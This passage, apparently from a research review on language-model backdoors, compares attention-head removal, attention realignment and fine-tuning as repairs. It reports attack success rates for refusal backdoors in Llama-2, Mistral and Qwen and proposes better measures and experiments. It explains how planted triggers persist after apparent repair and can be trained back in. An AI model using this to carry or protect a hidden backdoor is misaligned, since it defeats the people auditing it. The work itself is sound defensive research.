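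The two middle columns are the closest available comparison between removing whole heads and changing only their attention. Against BadNets and RIPPLe, the attention penalty worked better than removing heads, and its results varied far less between runs. Against LWP, it worked worse in the third row, failed completely in the fourth and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points. But both versions also fine-tuned all the weights, including the value and output matrices, so we can't tell how much of the repair happened in the attention computation.

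A newer method looks for heads whose attention patterns are too similar. Jin, Li and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, measured the cosine similarity between these patterns. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, the 99th percentile of this similarity rose from 0.915 on clean text to 0.992 with the trigger. Since harmless heads can also be similar, the method combines each head's highest similarity to another head with a measure of how strongly the head affects the loss. It trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads.

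Jin and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, the results (attack success rate / normal accuracy, %) were:

| Model | No repair | Realignment only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.6 / 90.9 | 18.5 / 83.5 | 50.3 / 90.3 | 11.4 / 88.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.0 / 97.0 | 11.5 / 84.5 | 31.1 / 93.3 | 8.5 / 94.1 |

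Realignment accounted for most of the repair but lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points, and fine-tuning then restored much of that accuracy. The method was less effective in Llama-2 classifiers, where attacks still succeeded 18 to 30% of the time, and against most backdoors that changed the tone of an answer.

These results suggest that changing attention can disable many backdoors, but neither study tested whether the repaired heads could still write the planted signal. Putting the original attention patterns back into the repaired model on triggered prompts could test this. If the response returned, the repair would have changed mainly where the heads attend and left what they write largely intact.

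### Measuring removal

A low attack success rate can also be misleading because it often counts only one exact answer. Yu and colleagues' refusal backdoor had to produce a fixed sentence beginning "I am sorry". If an edited model outputs "We are sorry" instead, the attack counts as a failure, although the user still gets no help.

This problem was large in a repeat of the Llama-2 experiment on new prompts. Removing 32 heads reduced the success rate to 65%, but 58 of the 256 answers contained some variation of "We are sorry". Another language model judged the full answers and found that the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time.

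The vector that Yu and colleagues subtracted from the residual stream also worked less well than it appeared to. Subtracting it at layer 20 gave the lowest success rate, but 69.5% of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so the usual measure had led to the wrong choice of layer.

A more useful measure compares the answers with those the model gives when there is no trigger:

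$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{good answers to triggered prompts after the edit}}{\text{good answers to the same kind of prompts without the trigger}}$$

In Llama-2, this was 30.5/65.6, or 46%, although the success rate had fallen by about 95%. In Qwen-2.5, it was 20.7/73.8, or 28%, although the success rate had fallen by about 75%. Removing heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests. Qwen's normal answers got worse after removing just two heads, and no number of removed heads helped against the backdoor in either model without causing this kind of damage.

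The exact-answer measure is especially poor for comparing edits to the detector with edits to the response, because an edit that only changes the wording of a refusal can score as well as one that stops the model from reacting to the trigger.

Some recent work also tests what the model can still do after the edit. *SafeSeek* (2026) disabled a refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing a very small circuit, and the model's scores on general tests stayed about the same. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) compares each repaired model with a "clean twin" that never had the backdoor. Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts. Models with fine-tuned additions in several layers stayed close to their twins, but most of those with additions in one layer fell well below them. These backdoors may be unusually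 easy to remove because the training method was designed to keep learned changes sparse.

A direct comparison of detector and response edits could start from one backdoored model and its clean twin. The researcher would edit only the queries and keys in one copy, only the values and output matrices in a second, and remove the same heads from a third. All three edits should reduce the heads' output on triggered prompts by the same amount. The test would then need to measure:

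- how often triggered prompts get the answers they would get without the trigger
- how far answers to ordinary prompts differ from the clean twin's
- whether the response returns when the heads get their original attention patterns back
- how many poisoned examples it takes to train the backdoor in again

Restoring the original attention patterns should bring the response back after the query-key edit, but not after the value edit or the removal of the heads. The retraining test could reveal whether a head still matches the trigger after an edit. By the gradient argument, a head that still gives the trigger most of its attention should quickly learn a new response to it, so the model copy with edited values may need fewer retraining examples than the copy without the heads.
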